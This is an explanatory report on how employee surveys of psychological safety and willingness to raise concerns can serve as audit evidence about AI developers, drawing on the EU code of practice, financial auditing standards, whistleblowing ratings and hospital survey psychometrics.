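# Employee surveys of psychological safety and willingness to raise concerns as evidence in audits of AI developers

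## What do these surveys measure, and what makes a survey audit evidence?

In employee surveys of psychological safety, staff report, usually anonymously, whether they can admit mistakes, disagree with colleagues and raise concerns at work without suffering for it. Organisational researchers have long used them to study how teams learn from errors. Auditors of AI developers now have a reason to look at these surveys too, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists them among the indicators of a healthy risk culture.

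By May 2025, twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published safety frameworks, documents that describe how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. As Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, outsiders, board members and employees in other departments often cannot tell whether a company follows its framework. The people who do the work know more, at least about their own part of it, but they may not be willing to talk about it.

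In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI developer works on a team that runs dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, for example. The company's safety framework requires the test before release. She suspects that colleagues cut the latest one short and that a full run might have produced a worse result. She can tell her team, her manager, the company's hotline or a regulator, or she can keep it to herself. The case is plausible, since *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that the company can meet a launch date.

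### Psychological safety and its neighbours

The standard definition of team psychological safety is "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking", from the management scholar Amy Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). Edmondson meant partly a risk to one's image, since a person who admits an error or asks for help may look incompetent. The risk can also be more tangible, because the people who form a bad impression may decide on promotions, raises or project assignments. The engineer runs both kinds of risk, because she will have publicly misread her own team's work if she is wrong about the test, and embarrassed whoever stopped it if she is right.

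Edmondson treated the belief as a property of the team. She expected team members to converge on it because they work under the same conditions and see the same incidents. But teams within one organisation can differ a great deal. In her earlier research on hospital care teams, one nurse told her that mistakes with toxic drugs were serious, so nurses were never afraid to tell the nurse manager. A nurse in another team at the same hospital told her, "You get put on trial!" An average across that hospital would have described neither team. People also mostly take the belief for granted and seldom examine it, so to answer a questionnaire they have to put into words something they may never have thought through.

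Psychological safety is easily confused with several related ideas. Edmondson noted that cohesiveness can make people less willing to challenge each other, so a close-knit team is not necessarily a safe one. She also did not mean permissiveness or constant cheerfulness. Trust is closer. She defined it as the expectation that others' future actions will be favourable to one's interests, and she regarded psychological safety as including trust but going beyond it, to a climate of mutual respect in which people are comfortable being themselves. The State of Michigan's *Questions about Psychological Safety Answered* adds that trust usually concerns two parties while psychological safety concerns the group, so an engineer may trust her manager entirely and still expect ridicule at the team meeting.

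Job satisfaction, a person's contentment with her work, pay and conditions, is less closely related to willingness to raise concerns and can even reduce it. Homewood and colleagues list the wish to keep a high salary among the reasons why staff at AI companies might not tell reviewers what they know, and a well-paid engineer who loves her job has more to lose. A general survey of staff morale is therefore a poor substitute for questions about speaking up.

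Psychological safety is a belief, whereas voice, silence and whistleblowing are behaviors. Employee voice means voluntarily raising a concern, idea or disagreement at work with someone who could do something about it. Silence means deliberately withholding one, so an employee who has noticed nothing wrong is not silent. This distinction matters when counting reports, because an empty hotline log could mean either that a company has no problems or that its staff are frightened. Whistleblowing is narrower than voice. It means disclosing what one believes to be wrongdoing to someone with the power to act on it, typically outside one's own line of management. The engineer exercises voice if she brings up the test at a team meeting, but she would be whistleblowing if she wrote to a regulator. Writers differ on whether calling the company's own hotline counts as whistleblowing.

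The risk she takes depends on whom she tells. Her teammates may welcome the question. Her manager sets her pay and may have ordered the test stopped. The hotline is a reporting channel, meaning any formal route by which staff can raise a concern, and her risk there depends on who reads the message and whether they can identify her. With a regulator, she may worry about her confidentiality agreement. Homewood and colleagues expect staff to have this worry even about talking to reviewers the company has invited. With everyone except her teammates, she also has to consider retaliation, which is any detriment someone imposes on her for raising the concern, from leaving her out of meetings to dismissing her. Her team can therefore be safe in Edmondson's sense while the other routes are not, and a questionnaire that asks only about "my team" would miss this.

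Psychological safety may not be enough to make the engineer speak, either. Edmondson proposed that people reveal an error when they expect no rejection and also believe that their team can do something useful with the information, which she called team efficacy. In her study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, psychological safety was associated with learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback and discussing errors, but team efficacy had no association of its own once she accounted for safety. That result, however, concerns a team's confidence in its own abilities. The engineer may instead doubt that the company will choose to rerun the test, even though it easily could. Homewood and colleagues count both this sense of futility and fear among the causes of self-censorship.

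It therefore helps to have a separate term for the organisation as a whole. A company's speak-up climate is its employees' shared perception of whether raising concerns there is safe and leads to action. It is broader than psychological safety because it covers managers, hotlines and the board as well as the team, and because it includes what happens after someone raises a concern. Surveys sold under either name may contain questions about both, so an auditor has to read the wording to know which one a score reflects.

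### Items, scales and response rates

A survey item is a single question or, more often, a statement, such as "In my team I can say that I think a test was inadequate." Respondents usually answer on an agreement scale, which runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the analyst gives each option a number, commonly from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. The response rate is the number of people who answered divided by the number the company invited.

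Suppose a developer invites 400 employees and 280 answer, a response rate of 70%. If 224 of them agree with the item, the company can truthfully report that 80% of respondents feel able to question a test, but those 224 are only 56% of the employees invited. The survey doesn't show what the 120 who didn't answer think, and the engineer may be one of them.

### What auditors require of evidence

A governance audit examines how a company manages risk and makes decisions. *Auditing large language models* (2023) distinguishes it from a model audit, which examines the language model itself, and an application audit, which examines products that companies build on top of the model. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine governance alongside a developer's models and computing hardware, and they count the organisation's safety and security culture as part of governance. They reason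 that an auditor who knows how a document came about, and what incentives its writers faced, can better judge how far to trust it.

A deeper audit would let the auditor examine more of a company's culture. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the auditor interviews some key staff and takes the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, the auditor interviews staff across several functions to check whether the company makes decisions the way its policies require. A cross-functional assessment of safety culture is added only at the third level, which they consider not yet feasible, but an auditor could use a survey before then. Homewood and colleagues, who write about the narrower task of reviewing whether a company complies with its own safety framework, say that organisation charts, board minutes and public statements give no insight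 into safety culture. They suggest anonymous surveys as one remedy for self-censorship but do not test them.

Standards for audits of AI developers are still at an early stage, so the most developed rules on what counts as evidence are those of financial auditing. American auditors of listed companies follow *AS 1105*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). British auditors follow *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) edition of the international standard ISA 500. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) is revising ISA 500. Its proposals, open for comment until December 15, 2026, include a new definition of audit evidence, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets the fourth quarter of 2027 as the target for the final standards.

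Both existing standards define audit evidence as the information an auditor relies on to reach a conclusion, and their criteria for judging it are relevance, reliability and quantity.

Relevance is the relationship between the evidence and the claim the auditor wants to test. Under AS 1105, it depends on whether the procedure tests the claim directly, on timing and on the level of detail. A survey item about teammates is only indirect evidence about the hotline. Answers from January are weak evidence about a team that got a new manager in March. A company-wide average is too broad if the auditor wants to know about the forty people who run dangerous-capability tests.

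The reliability of evidence depends on its source and how the auditor obtained it. The PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company above evidence from internal sources alone, and evidence the auditor obtained directly above evidence obtained indirectly. A slide from the personnel department showing a single favourable percentage is weak on both counts. When auditors use information the company produced, they must test its accuracy and completeness, or the company's controls over them, and decide whether it is precise and detailed enough. Using an outside survey firm only partly helps, because the firm handles the answers but they still come from employees, whose salaries and perhaps shares depend on the company.

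Auditors call the required quantity of evidence sufficiency. They need more evidence when the risk is higher and less when the evidence is better. The PCAOB adds that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, which applies with some force to surveys. If staff suspect that management can trace their answers, raising the response rate from 70% to 95% adds more answers from people with the same suspicion.

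Of the procedures in these standards, a staff survey most resembles inquiry, in which auditors seek information from knowledgeable people, sometimes through written questions. According to the PCAOB, asking company personnel does not by itself provide enough evidence that a control works. Under the FRC standard, inquiry may well produce evidence that something is wrong, but inquiry alone is ordinarily not enough to show that nothing is wrong. It seems reasonable to apply the same principle to surveys, in which case forty test engineers who say they are afraid to speak up would give an auditor stronger evidence than forty who say that all is well.

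### Three claims that a good result might support

If the figures are genuine, a good survey result directly supports the modest claim that staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. The auditor still needs to see the exact items, the list of people the company invited and the raw responses, meaning the individual answer records before any averaging or summarising.

To say that staff are comfortable raising concerns is a larger claim. An engineer who fears retaliation for reporting the test has some reason to fear admitting this in a survey, so the fear that the survey is supposed to detect can also distort its results. An honest answer can mislead too, since she may never have had an unwelcome concern to raise and may be guessing how people would react. An auditor who wants to make this claim needs grounds for thinking that respondents believed they were anonymous, as well as evidence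 from outside the survey, such as private interviews with current and former employees. The FRC notes that consistent evidence from different sources ordinarily gives more assurance than the same items considered individually. Where the sources conflict, both standards require the auditor to do the further work needed to resolve the matter, so averaging the survey with the interviews is not enough.

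An auditor of a safety framework most wants to know whether concerns are raised and acted on, and how comfortable employees feel doesn't settle that question. The engineer might feel entirely at ease, mention the test to her manager over lunch and hear nothing more about it, or she might be afraid and report it anyway. Most of the evidence on this question is in records. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors review escalation logs, release checklists and decision records. In the engineer's case, the auditor would look for an entry showing that someone received her concern and compared the length of the test with the plan, and then for either a second run or a written reason for not doing one.

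## Who asks AI developers for such surveys, and what is known of the results?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to an official request for these surveys. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* describes one way for makers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The independent experts who led the drafting call the code voluntary and assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Companies that sign the chapter take on its commitments, including one on risk culture, while the others must satisfy the Act some other way.

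### Measure 8.3 of the EU code

Under Measure 8.3, signatories commit to promoting a healthy risk culture and to making sure that the people responsible for managing systemic risks approach them in a reasoned and balanced way. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The measure includes seven examples of indicators of a healthy risk culture. A company meets the fourth when anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so and understand the company's framework.

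The fifth indicator is that staff actively use the internal reporting channels and the company acts on their reports. The others cover how leaders communicate about the framework, whether staff can challenge decisions, the incentives and independence of risk staff, whether the company reminds staff of its whistleblower policy each year, and whether it avoids retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

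A signatory can comply with Measure 8.3 without running a survey, by pointing to other indicators, because the measure gives only "examples", with "and/or" before the last. The neighbouring measures are worded more firmly. Under Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for risk, a company is presumed to comply if it follows the whole list, as appropriate to its models' risks. Measure 8.2 says that the resources for risk management "will include" staff, money, information and computing power, and the chapter's glossary makes whatever follows the word "including" a minimum. Under Measure 8.3, even an excellent survey result gives a company no presumption of compliance.

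The fourth indicator describes a favourable result, but the measure sets no threshold for one. In the earlier example, management could cite the 80% of respondents who felt able to question a test, and an auditor could reply that they were only 56% of the staff invited. The measure doesn't specify which percentage to use, which questions to ask, how often to ask them, whether contractors count as staff or who should run the survey.

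The drafters set much stricter requirements for tests of models. The glossary defines a standard of scientific rigour that applies to model evaluations but not to staff surveys. Companies can show this rigour by, for example, using large enough samples, reporting statistical significance and letting others reproduce the result. The glossary also defines "independent external" parties as those with no financial or operational dependence on the company, but Measure 8.3 does not require one.

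An auditor should keep the indicator's three parts separate because they need different questions. A survey can test awareness of channels and understanding of the framework. For example, if it asks staff where they would report a shortened safety test, the auditor can compare their answers with the actual procedure. Agreement with "I know how to report a concern" shows only that people think they know. Comfort with raising concerns has no correct answer to compare with. Staff might know the hotline number and the framework but still dread making the call, and a single average across all three parts would hide this.

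The term "channels" also needs to be defined. The experts who led the drafting recommended that the AI Office, the European Commission body to which signatories report, set up its own channel for whistleblowers. In late 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that the EU had just launched a secure reporting tool. Employees who know about the company hotline may not know about the EU tool.

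Under Measure 10.1, signatories also agree to keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations, which the AI Office can request. They must also keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk management so that they can show they have followed the chapter. The measure doesn't mention staff surveys. A company that cited one as evidence of a healthy risk culture would presumably have to give it to the AI Office on request, but the public might never see the result. Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

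California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework setting out their commitments and provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). If a developer included a yearly speak-up survey in its framework, the survey might therefore become enforceable in California while remaining an optional example in the EU.

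### What researchers propose

Homewood and colleagues suggest surveys that let employees share concerns without fear of identification, so the survey itself is a way of raising a concern. The indicator in the EU code instead uses a survey to measure how comfortable people are with raising one. In the first kind of survey, an engineer could report that someone cut short a safety test, which would give an auditor something specific to investigate. In the second, she would answer whether she would feel able to report such a test, which helps the auditor judge how many such leads staff are keeping to themselves.

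One questionnaire could contain both kinds of question, but a detailed answer can identify its writer when, for example, only a few people know that a particular test was shortened. Employees who notice this may become more guarded on the other questions too, so it would be safer to collect specific allegations separately.

Homewood and colleagues also list about two dozen sources of information that a reviewer could use, from organisation charts to model weights. The list includes staff interviews, casual conversations and attendance at meetings, but not surveys. The paper mentions surveys only as one of the steps a company can take to counter self-censorship, along with private interviews, stronger whistleblower protection and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow.

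Anonymity can't remove every cause of self-censorship that they describe. They cite a study in which groups behaved dishonestly when all their members stood to gain, and they suggest that the release of a model or a rise in the company's market value could have the same effect. They also point to legal liability, since a review showing that a company knew of a potential harm and did nothing could help establish negligence in court. An anonymous survey protects an engineer from a vengeful manager, but she still has a reason to give a reassuring answer if she worries about the value of her shares or wants to shield the company from a lawsuit.

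Brundage and colleagues count safety culture among the parts of an organisation that change slowly. They say auditors should examine these in depth perhaps once or twice a year, with additional reviews after new model releases and serious incidents. An annual survey fits this schedule well enough. By the same logic, an auditor might ask for a shorter survey after a company dismisses a prominent internal critic or rushes a launch.

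They also want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access to information without adequate justification. This rule could discourage a company that expects bad results from running a survey, since without one it would have nothing to withhold. The EU code doesn't prevent this, because its surveys are optional. An auditor can reduce the problem by asking for a survey at the start of the engagement, before anyone knows the results.

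### What outside raters score

Several organisations publish ratings of how AI developers handle risk, and some of the scores have names that could be mistaken for those of survey results. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, including risk culture and speak-up culture.

On risk culture, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, partly because it committed to interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs of risks. xAI received 50% because its framework says that the company may survey employees. xAI would ask them for their "views and projections of important future developments in AI", so the survey would collect forecasts, and the engineer could complete it without being asked about the shortened test.

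The speak-up scores vary more. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, each received 90%, Microsoft and xAI each received 75%, and OpenAI received 25%. Anthropic earned its score by committing to let people report noncompliance anonymously, protect them from retaliation, and send a report to the board when it concerns the officer who would normally receive it. It also committed not to impose non-disparagement agreements that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. OpenAI lost marks because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but contains no commitment against retaliation.

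These scores rate what companies have promised in writing, so Anthropic's 90% is not the share of its staff who feel safe speaking up. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with few public commitments may have stronger internal governance than its score suggests, and vice versa. Their explanation of the speak-up scores covers channels and protections but not what employees think of them.

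The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) examines written policies in more detail. It gives a policy marks for explicitly protecting people who report a breach of the company's safety framework, contact a government AI safety institute or reveal that the company deceived outside evaluators. Several companies scored zero on all of these provisions.

The Future of Life Institute also sent companies a questionnaire with sixteen questions about whistleblowing. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered at least part of it, while the Chinese developer Z.ai declined. The four that answered all said their whistleblowing function can open investigations on its own initiative, including into senior management. OpenAI and xAI said they set no specific timelines for acknowledging or resolving a report. xAI allows anonymous reports but said its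 policy specifies no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity.

All sixteen questions concern the company's policy and procedures, and the company itself answers them. None covers whether employees have heard of the policy or trust it. The answers can still help someone design a survey, because they show what staff ought to know. For example, Anthropic said that its policy combines anonymous reporting with technical protections, so survey designers could ask its staff whether they know this and whether they believe the protections work.

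### Surveys run from outside the companies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports insiders with concerns about AI companies, has put such questions directly to employees. In August 2025, its founder, Karl Koch, described an early survey on *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. AIWI made a separate survey link for each company and shared the links through its network and with individual insiders. It later added a public call for responses, which was still open at the time of the interview. It collected no names or contact details with the answers.

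Koch said that 55% of respondents worked at companies that claim to have a whistleblowing policy but did not know about it. The vast majority had received no training on it. More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and roughly half had little confidence that they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious risk. None was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.

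These results mostly concern the awareness part of the EU indicator. Koch also shared comments about fear, which AIWI had reworded to protect the respondents. One respondent expected that using the official channel would bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than outright dismissal. When the host asked about evidence of retaliation, Koch said there was very little data and that most of what he knew came from whistleblower support organisations and public cases.

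Koch did not say how many people had responded when he presented these percentages, which makes them hard to interpret. A figure of 55% could mean 6 people out of 11 or 110 out of 200. If the respondents were a random sample of staff, a 95% confidence interval, the usual range for sampling error, would run from about 28% to 79% in the first case and from about 48% to 62% in the second.

The sample was not random. The survey reached people through the network of an organisation that helps whistleblowers and through a public call for volunteers. Employees with a grievance may have been more likely to hear about it and to answer. But the most frightened employees may have avoided a questionnaire about whistleblowing, which would bias the results the other way. The response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw the call.

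AIWI also has a stake in the results, because it was campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The podcast's notes report that 100% of the insiders AIWI surveyed supported publication. The host, Nathan Labenz, had donated to AIWI and helped it raise money. The figures could still be accurate, and they give an auditor reason to ask each company whether its staff know about its policy, but they cannot be used as an estimate for any particular company.

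AIWI has developed another survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the survey's structure and questions. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core part takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. The questions cover awareness of concerns that people could raise, barriers to speaking up, how concerns are evaluated and the channels for disclosing them. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI recommends taking the survey on a personal device and a private network.

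An anonymous survey on the open internet needs some way to keep out people who don't work at these companies. AIWI describes four checks:

- It recruits through particular entry points, which give a first indication of who the respondents are and where they work.
- It looks at how people complete the survey and whether they move through it in inconsistent ways.
- It includes seemingly trivial questions that only someone inside these organisations should be able to answer.
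- After collecting the data, it removes responses with contradictions that suggest bad faith.

These checks should catch a casual impostor. They would be less effective against a former employee, who could answer the insider questions, or a current employee who carefully filled in the survey several times. AIWI could verify people more strictly by asking for a work email address, but respondents would then lose the anonymity that makes honest answers possible.

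The second check also seems to conflict with the privacy promise. AIWI says on its page that the survey involves "no metadata collection", but also that it monitors metadata on survey completion. The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, since AIWI says it doesn't track IP addresses or other identifying information. But an engineer who already worries that someone could trace her answers may notice the apparent contradiction and decide not to take the survey.

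AIWI says it will publish a report but will not compare or rank companies. This removes one incentive to exaggerate, because respondents cannot help or hurt their employer's standing. It also makes the report less useful to auditors, who need results for one company and often for one team within it. Even if AIWI published company-level results, an unknown share of the answers could not be assigned to a company, because the question about employers is optional. Auditors could still use the barriers that insiders mention to write questions for a survey of a whole workforce.

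### What the developers disclose

AI developers have mostly disclosed policies on this subject. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a public row over its restrictive agreements with departing staff. *Call on AI Companies*, an AIWI campaign post from the summer of 2025, lists OpenAI as the only one of six target companies to have published such a policy. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish its own, and The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI had updated its policy following similar steps by Anthropic.

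AIWI calls publishing a policy "Level 1" transparency. At "Level 2", a company also publishes statistics on how often staff use the internal channels and what happens to their reports. According to the campaign post *Call on AI Companies*, no major AI company published such data in 2025. When Transformer covered the subject, OpenAI had not committed to Level 2, and it was unclear whether Anthropic would.

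Some companies have not welcomed outside interest in their channels. Koch told Transformer that one AI company, which he declined to name, had sent a cease-and-desist letter about AIWI's campaign to the group. An outside group trying to survey a company's staff may meet the same resistance, and employees who hear of such a letter may conclude that taking part is risky.

Koch also said on the podcast that he knew of no frontier AI company that gave even its own staff regular figures on internal reporting. He said a company could tell them each quarter how many reports it had received, how many were still open, how many people had appealed, what retaliation it had observed and how satisfied the whistleblowers were. The satisfaction figure would have to come from some kind of survey, but only of people who had made a report, so it would leave out the engineer if she kept her doubts about the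 test to herself.

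## Which questionnaires exist, and how well do they measure?

Researchers and health services have surveyed staff about speaking up for years, and an AI developer can borrow from their questionnaires. Most come from hospitals, where silence about an error can kill a patient, but few individual questionnaires have a long record. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* identified ten measures of the climate for speaking up about patient safety, and eight of them appeared in only one of the studies it covered. A poor scale can do more harm in an audit than in research, because the auditor may clear a company whose staff are afraid to speak up.

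### Edmondson's seven items

Edmondson based her items partly on interviews and team meetings at the furniture manufacturer where she then ran her survey. Respondents rate seven statements on a seven-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". Four statements are favourable: members can bring up problems and tough issues, it is safe to take a risk, nobody would deliberately undermine the respondent's efforts, and the team values the respondent's skills. The other three are unfavourable, such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." The analyst reverses the scores for these three, so that a 7 becomes a 1. Edmondson mixed the two kinds to counter the habit of giving every statement the same answer.

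All seven statements are about the team. They cover a manager only if the respondent thinks of her as a member, and they don't cover the company, its hotline or its board.

The scale had a Cronbach's alpha of .82 among 427 members of 51 teams. Alpha is the usual statistic for reliability, the degree to which a score is free of random error. It relies on the idea that items measuring the same thing should rise and fall together from one respondent to the next. For a scale with k items, the formula is:

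α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total score equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the total spreads more widely and alpha moves towards 1. Researchers commonly accept an alpha of .70 or more.

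Edmondson published the 21 correlations between her seven items, which average about .40, so a reader can check the result. If each item has a variance of 1, the item variances sum to 7. The correlations, each counted twice, add about 16.6, so the variance of the total score is about 23.6. Alpha is then 7/6 × (1 − 7/23.6), or .82.

By the same arithmetic, a survey firm can raise alpha by adding questions, even if they are no better than the existing ones. With the same average correlation between items, three items would give an alpha of .66, fourteen would give .90 and forty would give .96. A high alpha on a long questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that its questions are good. It is also not evidence that employees answered honestly. If some frightened employees choose the most favourable answer throughout while their colleagues answer candidly, alpha may rise because the items correlate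 more strongly.

### Whether the score means what its name suggests

Construct validity is the extent to which a score reflects the thing it is named after. No single statistic can establish it, so researchers check whether the items group together as the theory predicts, whether the score is related to the things it should be, and whether it is distinct from measures of similar concepts (discriminant validity). They check the grouping with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many items. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor.

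Edmondson found mixed evidence that her psychological safety scale measures something distinct. When she analysed its items together with those on learning behaviour, they separated into two factors, as she had planned. But teams' average scores on the two scales correlated at .80, so teams that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. When managers outside the team rated its learning, the correlation with psychological safety was .60. The first correlation may be higher partly because the same people filled in both scales at one sitting, although outsiders also see less of what a team does. Edmondson concluded that her data could not conclusively separate psychological safety from related ideas, especially trust.

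This matters to auditors because, if the scale partly measures how much people trust and like their colleagues, a friendly team will score well whether or not anyone in it has ever challenged a test result.

### Three questionnaires from hospitals

The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire is based on a survey of airline crews, which researchers developed after finding that most airline accidents came from failures in teamwork, communication and speaking up. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire* (Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues, 2006) reports answers from 10,843 staff in 203 clinical areas in the United States, Britain and New Zealand. The questionnaire's items concern the respondent's own clinical area, for example "In this ICU, it is difficult to discuss mistakes." They form six scales: teamwork climate, safety climate, job satisfaction, perceptions of management, working conditions and stress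 recognition. The items about speaking up are in the first two. One in five respondents found it difficult to speak up about a problem with patient care, but the share ranged from 0% to 50% across clinical areas.

Sexton and colleagues estimated the questionnaire's reliability at .90, using an alternative to alpha because alpha assumes that all items are equally strongly linked to what they measure. They had to drop ten of the forty items to make their six-factor model fit the data. Even then, the model fitted differences between clinical areas less well than differences between individuals, which is a drawback for an auditor who mostly wants to compare teams. One measure of misfit was .04 within clinical areas and .17 between them, and the recommended maximum they cite is .10.

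A single reliability figure for a whole questionnaire can also hide less reliable scales within it. *Validation study of the safety attitudes questionnaire (SAQ) in public hospitals* reports an alpha of .91 for the Chinese version overall, but alphas as low as .66 for individual scales.

The Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), is broader still. The original 2004 version has 42 items in 12 dimensions, but the review of voice and silence measures counted only four items about speaking up, so an overall score would reveal very little about fear. The survey has a solid record in testing. Sorra and Dyer (2010), in *Multilevel psychometric properties of the AHRQ hospital survey on patient safety culture*, tested it on 50,513 respondents in 331 American hospitals and found its properties acceptable at the individual, unit and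 hospital levels, with a few exceptions such as the staffing items. AHRQ released a shorter version in 2019. Filiz and Yeşildal (2022), in *Turkish adaptation and validation of revised Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture*, used 32 items in ten scales and found alphas between .72 and .82 among 613 nurses at one hospital.

Two short scales come closer to what an auditor needs. In *‘Speaking up’ about patient safety concerns and unprofessional behaviour among residents*, Martinez, Etchegaray and colleagues developed one scale on speaking up about safety concerns and another on unprofessional behaviour, such as covering up an error. They tested both on residents (doctors in specialist training) at six American medical centres. The items in each scale formed a single factor, with an alpha above .70.

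Vanderbilt University's *Speaking Up Climate for Professionalism (SUC-Prof) Scale* (2015) reproduces all four items of the scale on unprofessional behaviour. Respondents rate whether speaking up "results in meaningful change in my clinical area", whether the culture there makes it easy, whether they see others doing it and whether colleagues encourage it. The scale thus covers both parts of a speak-up climate, safety and action. The second and third items also specify behaviour that doesn't involve the respondent or her patients. An engineer who suspects that colleagues cut a test short is in a similar position.

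Martinez and colleagues cited correlations below .85 between their scales and the teamwork and safety climate scales as evidence of discriminant validity. This is a lenient test, since two scales that correlate at .84 still share about 71% of their variance. The new scales were weakly related to residents' own reports of having spoken up, while the older ones were not, which is better evidence that they measure different things.

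Vanderbilt University warns that it has not tested how the second and third items perform without the phrases about behaviour that doesn't involve the respondent. An AI developer would have to replace "clinical area" with "research team" and "unprofessional behavior" with something like "breaches of our safety framework". After changes that large, the published alpha and factor structure are still a reason to try the items, but the company would have to retest them on its own staff.

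### The NHS questions on raising concerns

The yearly staff survey of England's National Health Service (NHS) has four organisation-level questions about raising concerns. The NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre's *Technical Guide to the 2025 Staff Survey Data* (2025) gives the wording. Two questions are about unsafe clinical practice. The first is whether respondents would feel secure raising concerns about it, and the second is whether they agree that "I am confident that my organisation would address my concern." The other two repeat these questions for anything that concerns the respondent.

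According to the National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025), 71.5% of staff in 2024 felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 56.8% believed that their organisation would act. For concerns about anything at all, the figures were 61.8% and 49.5%. Feeling safe and expecting action are therefore separate things to measure. The share who felt safe was also almost ten percentage points lower when the question covered any concern, so an AI developer could get a better or worse result by choosing whether to ask about "risks from our models" or "anything that worries me".

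The NHS combines the four questions into a "raising concerns" sub-score from 0 to 10. An organisation where everyone felt perfectly safe raising concerns but nobody expected any action would score near the middle, as would one whose staff were lukewarm on all four questions. An auditor should therefore ask for the answers to each question.

Alpha requires at least two items, so it can't measure the reliability of any single question here. To estimate that, the analyst can ask the same people the question again a few weeks later and check how closely their answers agree, provided that nothing has happened in between that would change them.

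### What happens when a scale moves to another workplace

Comparisons between groups depend on measurement invariance, which means that people who feel equally safe tend to give the same answers whatever group they belong to. Researchers usually test whether the same items form the same factors in each group, then whether each item is as strongly related to its factor in every group (equal loadings), and finally whether people who feel equally safe give the same average answer to each item. An analyst can safely compare the groups' averages only if the third test succeeds, at least approximately.

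Edmondson's statement "It is safe to take a risk on this team" shows how invariance could fail at an AI developer. A product designer will probably think of embarrassment and blame, as Edmondson intended. An engineer who tests models for dangerous capabilities may think of the risks a model poses and disagree because her team is careful. The engineer's team would then score lower than the designer's even if its members were just as comfortable with each other.

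Sexton and colleagues could not test invariance across countries or job categories. Invariance matters even within one health service. According to the Nuffield Trust's *Safety culture in the NHS*, nurses and midwives were among the most confident groups in the 2024 NHS survey, with 81% feeling secure about raising concerns over unsafe clinical practice. The percentages alone can't show whether nurses and midwives really are safer raising concerns than their colleagues, or whether "unsafe clinical practice" is a more familiar idea in their work.

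Recent studies show that Edmondson's scale does not always work as well in a new language or setting. In *The relationship between psychological safety, patient safety culture, and work engagement* (2026), Hata, Nitta and colleagues used a Japanese translation at a university hospital, where 2,734 employees responded. The seven items fitted a single factor poorly. The item about mistakes had a negative loading after the usual reversal, so people who gave safe answers elsewhere tended to agree that their team held mistakes against them. Hata and colleagues dropped that item, and the other six formed one factor with an alpha of .84.

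They suggest that the dropped item may work differently in hierarchical healthcare settings, but they also describe it as being about asking for help, which a different item covers. A translation problem seems equally possible. They expected dropping the item to do little harm, because the remaining items cover openness, risk-taking and mutual respect. The loss is more serious for an audit, because this item comes closest to covering retaliation. The abstract reports only that the analysis supported a one-factor model, so an auditor who read no further would not learn that the item was dropped.

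*Secure Base Leadership, Organizational Dehumanization, and Psychological Safety Among Intensive Care Nurses* describes a study that dropped another item from the Spanish version, the statement that no one on the team would deliberately undermine the respondent's efforts. Agreement is the favourable answer, but respondents tend to misread the statement because it is worded negatively. Dropping it raised alpha from .65 to .76. Two companies could therefore each report a "six-item Edmondson score" after leaving out different items.

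Other translations have done better, although published figures need checking too. *Mediating effect of psychological safety* reports an alpha of .81 for an Arabic version and an acceptable fit, with .91 and .95 on two common indices of fit, the CFI and the TLI. By the standard formulas, a one-factor model of seven items with a CFI of .91 should have a TLI of about .87, so at least one of the two figures is probably wrong.

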